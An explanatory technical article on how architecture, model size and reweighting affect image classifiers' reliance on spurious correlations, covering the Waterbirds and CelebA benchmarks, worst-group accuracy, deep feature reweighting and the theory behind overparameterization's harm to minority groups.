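# How Architecture and Model Size Affect the Core Features Learned under Spurious Correlation

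## Spurious correlations, core features and how they are measured

An image classifier learns to use whatever in its training images predicts the label. Some of these patterns don't predict the label outside the training set, and researchers call them spurious correlations. The usual example is Waterbirds, a benchmark with 4,795 training images in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. About 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and about 95% of the landbirds against land, so a network can do well in training by relying mostly on the background. It then tends to misclassify a duck in a forest. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that a standard network trained on these images had an average accuracy of 98.1%, but only 74.9% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

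Published results seem to conflict on whether larger networks have less of this problem. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that enlarging a model past the size at which it fits all its training data made it less accurate on birds with mismatched backgrounds. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared many pretrained networks and found that the most accurate ones, several of them very large, carried the most usable information about the bird. Bigger networks apparently rely more on the background and also represent the bird better. Both can be true, because a network may represent the bird well and still give the background more weight when classifying the image, and because the two teams scored their models in different ways.

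The same failure occurs in more serious applications, such as medical imaging. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers in the images, which correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. The effect of model size matters to people who worry about AI systems learning a proxy for the intended goal, because a classifier that has learned "water" instead of "waterbird" is a small, measurable case of that failure. If scale alone removed such proxies, ordinary progress would solve part of the problem, but if scale strengthened them, rising average accuracy could hide a worsening failure in the rare cases where the proxy doesn't match the goal.

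### Groups, worst-group accuracy and the benchmarks

A *core feature* is a property of the input that determines the label (y), such as the bird's shape in the Waterbirds dataset. A *spurious attribute* (a) is a property that correlates with the label in training but does not determine it, such as the background. A *group* consists of all the examples that share the same values of y and a. Waterbirds has four groups because it has two kinds of bird and two kinds of background. Its *minority groups* are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, which have few training examples and go against the usual correlation.

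Average accuracy conceals what happens in these groups. A classifier that ignored the bird entirely and read the background perfectly would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, which is 95%, and would get every minority image wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy. For a classifier f,

    WGA(f) = min over groups g of  Pr[ f(x) = y | (x, y) is in g ]

Worst-group accuracy is the share of test images that f classifies correctly in the group where that share is lowest. Sagawa and colleagues use worst-group error, which is 100% minus worst-group accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues call a network's score straight after training its *base* worst-group accuracy, to distinguish it from scores measured after some correction.

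The benchmark's makers deliberately broke the correlation in the Waterbirds test images, so a plain average over them would not describe performance on data like the training data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, instead weights each group's test accuracy by that group's share p_g of the training set:

    in-distribution accuracy(f) = Σ_g  p_g · accuracy_g(f)

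The 98.1% quoted above is an average of this kind. Landbirds on land make up 73% of it and waterbirds on land about 1%.

Izmailov and colleagues give the group counts for the two image benchmarks that this literature uses most:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% | 467 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 4% | 466 |
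| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 1% | 133 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% | 133 |
| CelebA hair colour | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44% | 8,535 |
| CelebA hair colour | non-blond man | 66,874 | 41% | 8,276 |
| CelebA hair colour | blond woman | 22,880 | 14% | 2,874 |
| CelebA hair colour | blond man | 1,387 | 1% | 182 |

Each Waterbirds image is a bird cut out of a photograph in CUB, a dataset that includes a pixel-level outline of each bird, and pasted onto a scene from another dataset, Places. In the validation split, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The test split has 2,225 landbirds on water and the training split has 184, according to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023).

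CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs in which the label is whether the person is blond and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men are the only rare group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 images, while non-blond men and women are nearly equal in number. A classifier that called every man non-blond would correctly classify about 98% of the men in the training set.

Three other datasets recur. WILDS-FMOW contains satellite images in 62 classes of building or land use. Its groups are regions of the world, ranging from Europe with 34,816 training images to Africa with 1,582. CXR-14 is a set of chest X-rays in which the label is a collapsed lung and the spurious attribute is a chest drain, which treats it. Because the dataset has no known images of healthy patients with drains, researchers compute one AUC for sick patients with a drain and another for those without, and report the lower.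 The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. MultiNLI is a text benchmark of sentence pairs in which negation words such as "never" are correlated with the label "contradiction". Only 1,521 of its roughly 206,000 training pairs combine negation with the label "entailment".

Worst-group accuracy has weaknesses as a measure, whatever network is being tested. Some Waterbirds labels are wrong, as Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, though they keep the uncorrected labels, like most of the field. A group such as "waterbird on land" also mixes many species. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a test in which the mix of species within the Waterbirds minority group shifted moderately, and most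 existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. A good score on the standard test set is therefore somewhat weaker evidence about minority birds in general than about the particular birds in that set.

### Deep feature reweighting

Worst-group accuracy measures a network's decisions but doesn't show why they go wrong. The network may never have learned to represent the bird, or it may represent the bird well but weight the background too heavily in its last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues devised deep feature reweighting (DFR) to fix the second problem, and Izmailov and colleagues then used it to measure how well networks represent core features.

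DFR treats a network as two parts. The feature extractor e, which is every layer except the last, turns an image x into a list of numbers e(x), called the image's *embedding*. The last layer is linear and classifies the image using a weighted sum of those numbers. DFR keeps the extractor and replaces the last layer.

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the imbalanced training set, then freeze the feature extractor.
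2. Take held-out images with known groups, normally the validation split. Keep all the images in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others. On Waterbirds this gives 4 × 133 = 532 images, among which the background no longer predicts the bird.
3. Compute the embedding of each image, and rescale every coordinate to have mean zero and standard deviation one.
4. Fit a logistic regression from embeddings to labels, with an L1 penalty on the weights.
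5. Repeat with ten different balanced subsets, average the ten sets of weights, and use the average as the new last layer.

The worst-group accuracy of the resulting classifier on the test set is the DFR worst-group accuracy. With z_i for the rescaled embedding of image i and labels y_i coded as +1 and −1, step 4 finds the weights w and offset b that minimize

    ‖w‖₁ + C · Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i (w·z_i + b)))

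The sum is small when the classifier puts every image firmly on the correct side. The term ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Penalizing it pushes many weights to exactly zero, and C sets the balance between the two terms. Kirichenko and colleagues try seven values of C between 0.01 and 1, fitting the classifier on half the validation data and comparing the results on the other half. They then refit on all the validation data with the chosen value.

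These details affect the measured accuracy. The embedding of a ResNet-50, the usual network on Waterbirds, has 2,048 coordinates, and only about 500 images are available to set the weights. Kirichenko and colleagues found that removing the L1 penalty lowers worst-group accuracy after DFR on Waterbirds from 92.9% to 87.7%. On CelebA, a single fit gives about 85%, while the average of three gives 88.6%.

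Still, 92.9% is far above the 74.9% that the same network scored before DFR, which did not change the feature extractor's weights. The information about the bird must already have been in the embedding, in a form that a linear layer can use. Kirichenko and colleagues also checked this without DFR, by testing networks on images of birds cut out and placed on plain grey backgrounds. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation scored 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. Another, trained with no minority images, scored 38.4% on ordinary images and 94% on grey ones. For comparison, a network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%.

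DFR's benefit comes mostly from the balance of the held-out data. Hill and colleagues found that retraining the last layer brings no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out data have the same group proportions as the training set, but a large improvement when the proportions are more even. This is consistent with the view that DFR reweights features the network already has.

The same regression can predict the spurious attribute instead of the label. Izmailov and colleagues call this variant s-DFR, and its worst-group accuracy measures how well the background can be decoded from the embedding. For a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds without data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), s-DFR reached 91.4%. DFR reached 91.1% for the bird in their standard run. The embedding therefore encodes both about equally well, and a high DFR score is not evidence that it encodes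 the background less strongly.

The score may miss some of what a convolutional network has learned, because it measures only information that a linear layer can extract, and some information may be lost just before that layer. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) attribute this loss to average pooling, which reduces each channel's map of the image to a single number by averaging over all positions. They trained networks on images that combine a handwritten digit, the spurious part, with a photograph, the core part. At most positions on a map, the activation depended almost entirely on one part or the other, but each map as a whole depended on both, so averaging mixed them.

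Chew and Wang then replaced the average with a learned weighting of positions, retrained together with the last layer on balanced data. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, minority-group accuracy rose from 75.6% under DFR to 79.0% on the joined images, and from 73.3% to 74.6% on Waterbirds. Having more parameters to adjust could explain part of the gain, but a version of DFR that also retrained the last convolutional layer, and so adjusted even more parameters, did worse than their method on the dataset where they compared the two. DFR therefore underestimates how much core-feature information these networks contain, by an amount that varies between datasets. The amount may also vary between architectures, which would affect comparisons between them, but Chew and Wang tested only convolutional networks.

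The small size of the balanced set is another difficulty. Delzer and Bender stress that the smallest group limits it, and in their own experiments, which imitate the scarcity of medical data, a validation split could contain just two images from a minority group. The standard benchmarks are less extreme, but half of the 182 blond men in CelebA's validation split is still only 91 images. An accuracy near 90% measured on 91 images has a standard error of about three points, which makes the choice of C noisy. Moving to a bigger network also changes how hard the regression is, as well as how good the features are, because a ResNet-18 embedding has 512 coordinates and a ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048, while the number of balanced images stays the same.

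DFR is also not guaranteed to find the best linear layer that the features allow, which Izmailov and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. Hill and colleagues add that equal group proportions may not maximize worst-group accuracy, though they often come close. Because all these shortcomings lower the DFR score, it is best treated as a rough lower bound. A high score is good evidence that the core feature is readable, while a low score is much weaker evidence that it is missing.

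A high DFR score does not show that a network learned the core feature from data with a spurious correlation, because features learned for one purpose can serve another. Kirichenko and colleagues applied DFR to a ResNet-50 that had trained only on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs, and it scored 88.7% on Waterbirds. They also trained a small network to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1 and found that its features, with a new last layer, separated 7 from 9 with 92.5% accuracy.

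### Architectures, size and training objectives

Most of the evidence concerns three families of network. *ResNet* (residual network) is convolutional, meaning that each layer slides small filters across the image. Early layers therefore respond to small neighbourhoods and later ones to progressively larger regions. Skip connections add the input of each block of layers to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. Names such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 include the number of layers.

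*ConvNeXt*, from 2022, is also convolutional. Its designers started from a ResNet and added choices that had worked well in transformers, including larger filters and a different form of normalization. The versions in this literature range from Small to XLarge.

A *vision transformer*, or ViT, cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. Its layers then apply attention, which updates each patch's vector with a weighted mixture of all the patches' vectors, so opposite corners of the image can influence each other from the first layer. Chew and Wang note that such architectures have less built-in spatial structure than convolutional networks and therefore often rely on large-scale pretraining to learn it.

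A network's size can refer to its *width*, the number of channels or units in each layer, or its *depth*, the number of layers. Sagawa and colleagues widened a ten-layer ResNet in steps, from a width setting of 1 to 96, while keeping its depth fixed. Going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 mostly adds depth, and going from ViT-Base to ViT-Large adds both. In published comparisons, larger networks often also have more *pretraining*, which is training on a large general dataset before *fine-tuning*, or further training on the target dataset. The usual pretraining sets are ImageNet-1k, with about 1.3 million images in a thousand categories, and ImageNet-22k, with around 14 million in some 22,000. Pretraining matters a great deal on a dataset as small as Waterbirds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on it from random weights, worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and DFR raised it only to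 53.9%.

The training objective also varies between studies. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the n training examples, where the loss ℓ_i is a number that grows as the prediction for example i gets worse:

    ERM:          (1/n) Σ_i  ℓ_i
    reweighting:  (1/n) Σ_i  ℓ_i / p_g(i)

*Reweighting* divides each example's loss by p_g(i), the share of the training set in example i's group, so that every group contributes equally to the total. On Waterbirds, this gives each waterbird on land a weight of about 86 and each landbird on land a weight of about 1.4. *Subsampling* balances the groups by discarding data instead. It would cut every Waterbirds group to 56 images, leaving 224 of the 4,795.

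Both methods require group labels for the training set, whereas *class balancing* requires only class labels. Hill and colleagues distinguish three ways to balance classes: discarding examples from the larger class, sampling each class equally often, or giving more weight to the loss on the smaller class. On Waterbirds, none of these would remove the correlation, since about 95% of each kind of bird would still appear on its usual background.

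As a network grows, its accuracy on the training set rises until it reaches 100%. The size at which this happens is the *interpolation threshold*, and a model with enough parameters to fit every training example is *overparameterized*. Sagawa and colleagues use "overparameterized" for sizes well beyond the threshold. The threshold depends on the data as well as the network, so a model that is overparameterized for the 4,795 images of Waterbirds may not be for the 162,770 of CelebA. A network that fits every training image in Waterbirds also fits the 56 waterbirds on land, which it can do by learning what a waterbird looks like or by memorizing those images.

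## The case that larger models rely more on the spurious attribute

Sagawa and colleagues tested how well models classify new minority images as model size increases past the interpolation threshold. They trained the models with reweighting, a standard remedy for spurious correlations. Large models still had a higher worst-group error than small ones, even though their average error was lower.

Conference slides by Sagawa and colleagues illustrate the problem this remedy addresses. A standard Waterbirds model had an average error of only 3%, but it misclassified 21% of landbirds on water and 40% of waterbirds on land, compared with 0.4% of landbirds on land and 5% of waterbirds on water.

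### Two experiments on model size

The first experiment used CelebA and the ten-layer ResNet, whose width setting multiplies the number of channels in every layer. A convolutional layer has a separate filter for each pair of input and output channels, so most layers have about 9,200 times as many weights at width 96 as at width 1.

The second experiment used Waterbirds and a much simpler model. A ResNet-18 with fixed weights turned each image x into an embedding e(x) of 512 numbers. The researchers took m random weighted sums of those numbers, known as random projections, and passed each sum through a fixed nonlinear function φ. They then fitted a logistic regression to the results:

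    f(x) = w · φ(V e(x)) + b

V is a fixed random matrix with m rows, so training sets only the m weights in w and the offset b. Because of φ, each new projection gives the classifier another way to separate the images, even beyond 512 projections. The extra projections would otherwise add nothing, because every projection would be a combination of the same 512 numbers. The number of projections ranged from 1 to 10,000, more than twice the number of training images.

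With reweighted training, the results were:

| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ResNet-10 | Logistic regression on random projections |
| Range of sizes | Width 1 to 96 | 1 to 10,000 projections |
| Worst-group error of a small model | 25.6% (width 1) | 26.6% (90 projections) |
| Worst-group error of models with zero training error | Over 60% | 42.4% at best |

On CelebA, an error above 60% is worse than guessing at random between the two labels. Average test error fell as the models grew, so someone choosing a model by average accuracy would pick a large one and see little sign of the problem. Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA. If their error rose from 25.6% to 60%, the average would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points, and small improvements on the other groups would more than offset that increase.

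The feature extractor in the Waterbirds experiment never changed, so the embedding held the same information about the bird at every model size, and the larger models can't have done worse by learning poorer features. The CelebA networks learned their own features, and worst-group error doesn't show whether a wider network represented hair colour less well or represented it just as well but gave it less weight. The harm appeared in two very different kinds of model, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of either. But the evidence comes from only two datasets, and neither experiment compared pretrained networks of different sizes.

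### Why the harm depends on reweighting

Sagawa and colleagues' experiments show that reweighting can help a small model, but that a large one loses most of this benefit once it fits the training data. When they used ERM instead, worst-group error was high at every size, so the experiments don't show that enlarging an ordinarily trained classifier makes it rely more on the background.

The accuracy of a classifier that uses only the background helps explain the difference. On Waterbirds, such a classifier gets 95% of the training images right, so a small model trained with ERM has little to gain from learning about the bird. Under reweighting, the same classifier's weighted accuracy is only 50%, no better than guessing, so a small model has to use the bird to do well. A large model can instead use the background for most images and memorize the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues also prove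 that a linear classifier that fits every training example can end up with this solution.

Their earlier study, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found a similar interaction without changing the size of the network. It fine-tuned ResNet-50s with either ERM or *group DRO*, a method that keeps shifting weight towards the groups with the highest loss. The researchers either let the networks fit the training data or prevented this, using a strong penalty on large weights or stopping training early. Converted to worst-group test error, the results were:

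| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings, training data fitted | 40.0% | 23.1% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 78.7% | 15.4% | 62.2% | 13.3% |
| Early stopping | 93.3% | 14.0% | 75.0% | 11.7% |

Preventing a perfect fit improved group DRO and made ERM worse. With a strong penalty, the Waterbirds network trained with ERM classified only 35.7% of its worst group correctly even on the training set, because errors on that group's 56 images add very little to the average loss. When the networks fitted all the training data, the two objectives gave the same worst-group error on CelebA, but group DRO kept part of its advantage on Waterbirds. Fitting the training data therefore does not always cancel the effect of the objective.

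The same study also tested reweighting by sampling every group equally often. With the weight penalty and stopping time tuned, the reweighted ResNet-50s had worst-group errors of 12.0% on Waterbirds and 16.7% on CelebA. Both are lower than the best small-model results in the experiments on size, although a ResNet-50 is far larger than a ResNet-10 of width 1. Pretraining may account for some of the gap, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The results do show that a large network can benefit from reweighting if something stops it from fitting every example.

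More general research on weighting training examples unequally suggests the same. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) describes tests of weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 on several architectures and tasks. The weights had a significant effect early in training, but for most ratios the result eventually became indistinguishable from unweighted training. Penalizing the model's squared parameters restored some of the effect, but dropout, which limits overfitting by randomly switching off units during training, did not.

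*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tracked this process in a small convolutional network trained on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network distinguished the two large classes from each other by step 40, large classes from small ones by step 150, and the two small classes from each other only at step 183. With reweighting, it had improved on all four classes by about step 70.

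They explain the order with a simplified model in which the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the matrix of training labels. If the large classes have R times as many examples, the distinctions among them are about √R times stronger. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its frequency makes the learning times roughly equal. But because the model has enough parameters to fit all the labels, it reaches the same final state with or without the weights. These experiments support only part of Sagawa and colleagues' account. They help explain why the weights stop mattering in a large model, but because they involved rare classes and no spurious attribute, they don't show that such a model then uses the background.

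*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that the harm from overparameterization appeared under reweighting, and it analyses ERM instead. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that larger models trained with ERM did no worse on their worst group and sometimes did better.

A theoretical result also favours larger models under ERM. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) study regression on random features, using a model much like the Waterbirds one above but with a numerical output. Majority and minority inputs have the same distribution, but the rule connecting input to output differs between the groups. They prove that overparameterization always improves minority predictions in this setting. In an ordinary linear model, however, they find that it makes minority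 predictions worse if the data contain little noise, so the effect of size depends on the kind of model.

This result doesn't contradict the Waterbirds experiment, because it doesn't involve a spurious correlation. Maity and colleagues' inputs don't indicate which group an example belongs to, and they contain no feature that, like the background in Waterbirds, predicts the output correctly for most examples and incorrectly for the rest. The model does poorly on the minority group because the majority follows a different rule.

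### Two conditions for the harm

Sagawa and colleagues built a simulation because photographs differ in too many ways to show which property of the data makes large models do worse. The simulation has 3,000 training points, each with a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either +1 or −1. The *majority fraction* is the share of points in which a and y are equal. They set it to 0.9, which leaves 300 points in which a and y differ.

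The input has two parts, each a list of numbers. Every number in the core part equals y plus random noise, and every number in the spurious part equals a plus random noise:

    core part:       y + noise with variance σ²_core = 100
    spurious part:   a + noise with variance σ²_spu  = 1

With these variances, a single number from the core part has the same sign as y about 54% of the time. A single number from the spurious part has the same sign as a about 84% of the time. A model can do better by combining many numbers, but the spurious attribute remains much easier to read than the label. Sagawa and colleagues measure this difference with the *spurious-core information ratio*:

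    spurious-core information ratio = σ²_core / σ²_spu

It is 100 here, and a higher value means the spurious part is more informative about a than the core part is about y.

They trained reweighted logistic regressions on random projections of this input. As with the photographs, models well past the interpolation threshold had higher worst-group error than smaller ones. The core part is very noisy, so large models might overfit the noise even without a spurious correlation. To test this, the researchers removed the spurious part and left the core part as noisy as before. Larger models then no longer did worse, so the harm required a spurious feature.

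In the simulation, the effect of model size depended on two properties of the data, the majority fraction and the information ratio. Overparameterization increased worst-group error when both were high and reduced it when either was low enough. A model that relies on the spurious attribute has to memorize 300 exceptions when the majority fraction is 0.9, but 1,500 when it is 0.5, where the attribute no longer predicts the label at all. When the information ratio is low, the model can no longer read the spurious attribute more reliably than the core feature, which removes the other advantage of relying on it. The simulation therefore predicts that size will hurt on some datasets and help on others, even under the same reweighted objective.

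It is harder to say where a real dataset falls. On Waterbirds, the majority fraction is 95%. On CelebA, blond women and non-blond men together make up only 55% of the training images, which looks nearly balanced, yet worst-group error rose more there than on Waterbirds. CelebA's imbalance is concentrated in the blond class, which is 94% women. The relevant majority fraction is probably the one within each class, but the simulation can't distinguish its effect from that of the overall fraction because the two classes mirror each other, making both fractions equal.

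Nobody can calculate the information ratio for photographs in the same way, because photographs don't have separate core and spurious numbers with known variances. The ratio may also depend on the network. A pretrained extractor that makes bird shape easy to read would presumably lower the effective ratio, and extra size should then do less harm or even help, based on the simulation. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 whose embedding encoded the bird and the background about equally well may be closer to this case than to a ratio of 100.

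*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) isolates memorization more directly in a later simulation, which compares two versions of a classification problem with a spurious feature. In the version without memorization, a model trained with ERM first learns the spurious feature, which fits the majority. It then has to shift to the core feature to fit the remaining examples, after which it classifies new minority examples perfectly. In the other version, each example has its own identifying noise. The model uses that noise to memorize the minority examples, so it doesn't shift to the core feature and fails on new minority examples. This supports Sagawa and colleagues' explanation and extends it to ERM, at least in a simple setting. It doesn't show that real networks trained with ERM get worse as they grow, since a small real network may never fit the minority examples.

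### Training large models on less data

If a high majority fraction is part of the cause, lowering it should help large models. Sagawa and colleagues lowered it by subsampling, which on CelebA left 5,548 images, or 3.4% of the training set. A large model trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1%. When models were trained on all the data with reweighting, the best small model had a worst-group error of 25.6%, and the large models had over 60%.

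This is strong evidence that capacity alone does not cause the harm, which seems to come from combining a large model with imbalanced data. Worst-group error fell when the training set was subsampled from 162,770 images to 5,548, and larger models then did better than smaller ones. If spare capacity were enough to cause the harm, subsampling should have raised the error, because a network that can fit 162,770 images has even more spare capacity when it has only 5,548 to fit.

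Reweighting and subsampling may give such different results because subsampling removes most of the examples for which the gender shortcut works. With reweighting, a model that fits all the training data must still fit more than 160,000 majority and minority images, and the easiest way may still be to use gender for most of the blond people and memorize the men. In their slides, Sagawa and colleagues describe a tension between using all the data and using a large model. Each lowers average error, but combining them did not give good worst-group error in their experiments.

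Subsampling has also worked with pretrained networks. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared it with reweighting on ResNet-50s in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tuning each method over 50 combinations of settings. Worst-group error on Waterbirds was 10.9% with subsampling and 12.4% with reweighting. On CelebA it was 14.4% and 15.7%. These differences are small, with standard deviations of one to two points across runs, so careful tuning removed most of subsampling's advantage.

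The advantage returned among models with weak regularization and no early stopping. Averaged over two image and two text datasets, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and by 1.5 for subsampling. ERM lost 9.4 points, so it also depended on regularization. Subsampling the classes without regard to groups lost 8.5 points, which shows that having less data to fit is not enough to keep a model stable over long training. The stability came from balancing the groups, which removes the correlation between label and attribute.

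The best settings on Waterbirds follow a similar pattern. Idrissi and colleagues' best reweighted networks stopped after about 3 of a possible 360 passes through the data and used the strongest weight penalty available. The best subsampled ones ran for about 175 passes with a penalty a hundred times weaker. The number of passes exaggerates the contrast, because a subsampled pass covers only 224 images, but the subsampled networks still processed more than twice as many images in total.

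Idrissi and colleagues also point out that stopping a reweighted run early resembles subsampling. The run samples minority images so often that the network soon sees nearly all of them, but it may have seen only some of the majority images when training stops. Early stopping may therefore help partly because the network trains on fewer majority examples, as well as because it has less time to memorize.

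Discarding data will not help in every case. Maity and colleagues prove that subsampling the majority improves minority predictions in their overparameterized regression model, but *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) shows that the benefit can depend on the shape of the data. It analyses a linear classifier for one class with p examples and another with m, where p is much larger. If the examples follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, training on all of them shifts the decision boundary by about

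    √(2 log(p/δ)) − √(2 log(m/δ))

where δ is a small probability that sets how certain the result is. The larger class contains more extreme examples simply because it has more examples, and these push the boundary towards the smaller class. Subsampling makes p equal to m, so the shift disappears. If the examples instead follow a uniform distribution, which has no long tails, a larger sample reaches hardly any further than a small one, and the boundary ends up in the same place with or without the discarded data.

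## Why a model that fits every training example may prefer the spurious attribute

A network can reach zero training error by using the background and memorizing the exceptions, or by learning the bird and memorizing the images in which the bird is hard to make out. The choice between these solutions therefore depends on which one the training method tends to reach. Sagawa and colleagues found that, in a linear model, training favours the solution that needs less memorization.

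### A linear model with room to memorize

The model simplifies their simulation. The label y and the spurious attribute a are the same as before, but the core and spurious parts are now one number each, and the input also contains N noise numbers:

    core number:      y + noise with variance σ²_core
    spurious number:  a + noise with variance σ²_spu
    noise numbers:    N numbers, each with mean 0 and variance σ²_noise / N

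The classifier is a logistic regression with one weight for each number, and its prediction is the sign of

    f(x) = w_core · x_core + w_spu · x_spu + w_noise · x_noise

The noise numbers contain no information about the label, but the model can use them to memorize training points. N represents model size. When N is much larger than the number of training points n, the noise vectors of any two points are almost orthogonal, and each has a squared length close to σ²_noise. Suppose training adds α times one point's noise vector to w_noise. The output for that point changes by about α·σ²_noise, while the output for every other point, including every test point, hardly changes. The model can therefore correct its answer on one training point without learning anything that applies to other points. This increases the squared length of the weights by about α²·σ²_noise.

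### Why reweighting stops mattering

The margin m_i of a training point is y_i · f(x_i), which is positive when the prediction is correct. With N far above n, some choice of weights gives every point a positive margin, so the data are linearly separable. Scaling up those weights then pushes the logistic loss toward zero. No finite weights minimize the loss, and the predicted labels depend only on the direction of the weights.

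For large c, the loss on point i is about exp(−c·m_i). Reweighting multiplies it by some constant k_i:

    k_i · exp(−c·m_i) = exp(−(c·m_i − log k_i))

Reweighting is thus equivalent to subtracting log k_i from c·m_i. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land has a weight of about 86, and log 86 is about 4.5. Subtracting 4.5 matters a lot when c·m_i is 5 but hardly at all when it is 5,000. As c goes to infinity, the points with the smallest margin dominate the loss whatever their weights. Reweighted and unweighted training therefore converge to the same *max-margin classifier*, the weight vector of length 1 whose smallest margin is as large as possible. Gradient descent only approaches this classifier as the number of steps goes to infinity, which helps explain why reweighting can still work if training stops early.

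The same classifier has a second description. Instead of fixing the length of the weights at 1, rescale them so that the smallest margin is 1. A larger margin per unit of length now means shorter weights, so the max-margin classifier is also the *minimum-norm separator*:

    minimize    ‖w‖² = w_core² + w_spu² + ‖w_noise‖²
    subject to  y_i · f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training point i

Every memorized point adds to ‖w_noise‖². Minimizing the norm therefore penalizes memorization, even though nobody put such a penalty into the loss.

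### Counting the memorized points

Sagawa and colleagues compare separators that ignore the core number with separators that ignore the spurious number. With n_min for the number of minority points and γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ for positive constants, they prove that for large N, with high probability:

    Proposition 1 (spurious only):  some separator has    ‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ · n_min / σ²_noise
    Proposition 2 (core only):      every separator has   ‖w‖² ≥ γ₃ · n / σ²_noise

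A model that uses the spurious feature fits the majority with one modest weight and has to memorize only the minority. Because the core feature is noisy, a model that uses it has to memorize a fixed fraction of the training set, across all groups. If the minority is small enough, the model that uses the spurious feature has the lower norm.

The following example illustrates the comparison with numbers that are not from the paper. It has 1,000 training points, a core noise variance of 1, no noise in the spurious number, and exactly orthogonal noise vectors of squared length s. We ignore w_core² and w_spu², which is reasonable if s is far below 100, because memorization then adds much more to the squared norm than either weight does.

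Suppose 50 of 1,000 training points (5%) are minority points and the spurious weight is 1. The 950 majority points then have a margin of exactly 1 and need no memorization. The 50 minority points have a margin of −1, so each needs a correction of 2 to reach a margin of 1. This correction requires α = 2/s, which adds α²·s = 4/s to the squared norm. Together, the 50 corrections add 50 × 4/s = 200/s.

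A core-only model with weight w gives a point the margin w(1 + z), where z is standard normal noise, and has to make up any shortfall below 1. Its expected cost is

    (1000/s) · E[ max(0, 1 − w(1 + z))² ]

This value is lowest at w ≈ 0.68, where it is about 462/s. The value for the spurious solution is less than half that. With 20% minority points, the spurious solution's value rises to 200 × 4/s = 800/s, while the core-only value stays the same because the core number is equally noisy in every group.

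| Minority share | Spurious weight of 1 | Best spurious weight | Best core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200/s | 190/s | 462/s |
| 20% | 800/s | 640/s | 462/s |

With the best weight on each side, the preference flips at a minority share of about 13%.

The minimum-norm separator can use both numbers. When 5% of the training points are from the minority, it has a spurious weight of about 0.84 and a core weight of about 0.47, and it misclassifies about 78% of new minority points. At 20%, the weights are about 0.45 and 0.63, and the error is about 39%. A classifier that used only the core number would misclassify 16% of every group, which is less than half the minority error of even the separator trained with 20% minority points.

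The example also shows why subsampling works where reweighting fails. Reweighting does not change the minimum-norm separator. Cutting the majority from 950 points to 50 lowers the squared norm of the core-only separator from 462/s to about 46/s, below the 100/s of the best spurious-only separator.

### Theorem 1 and its conditions

Sagawa and colleagues' main theorem covers all separators, including those that mix the two numbers. It requires:

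    minority share ≤ 1/2001  and  n_min ≥ 100
    σ²_core  ≥ 1
    σ²_spu   ≤ 1 / (16 · log(100 · n_maj))
    σ²_noise ≤ n_maj / 600²

Here n_maj is the number of majority points. Under these conditions, for every N above some threshold, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. A model with no noise numbers, trained with reweighting, has a worst-group error below 1/4. The proof of the 1/4 bound assumes a minority share of exactly 1/2001, a core variance of 1, no spurious noise and unlimited data.

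The theorem's conditions are extreme. The minority must have at least 100 points but make up less than 1 in 2,000 of the training set, so the training set must have more than 200,000 points. The variance of the spurious noise must then be below about 0.004, which puts the spurious-core information ratio above roughly 270. The minority share in Waterbirds is about 1 in 20, so the theorem proves that large size can cause the harm but does not predict that it will on Waterbirds. The illustration above, with its 5% minority, suggests that the harm can occur without such extreme numbers, although the proof needs them. The paper's simulation, with a 10% minority, is still the better evidence for moderate imbalance.

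The bound of 2/3 applies to ERM as well as reweighting, because both converge to the same classifier. This fits the image experiments, in which large reweighted models lost most of their advantage over ERM.

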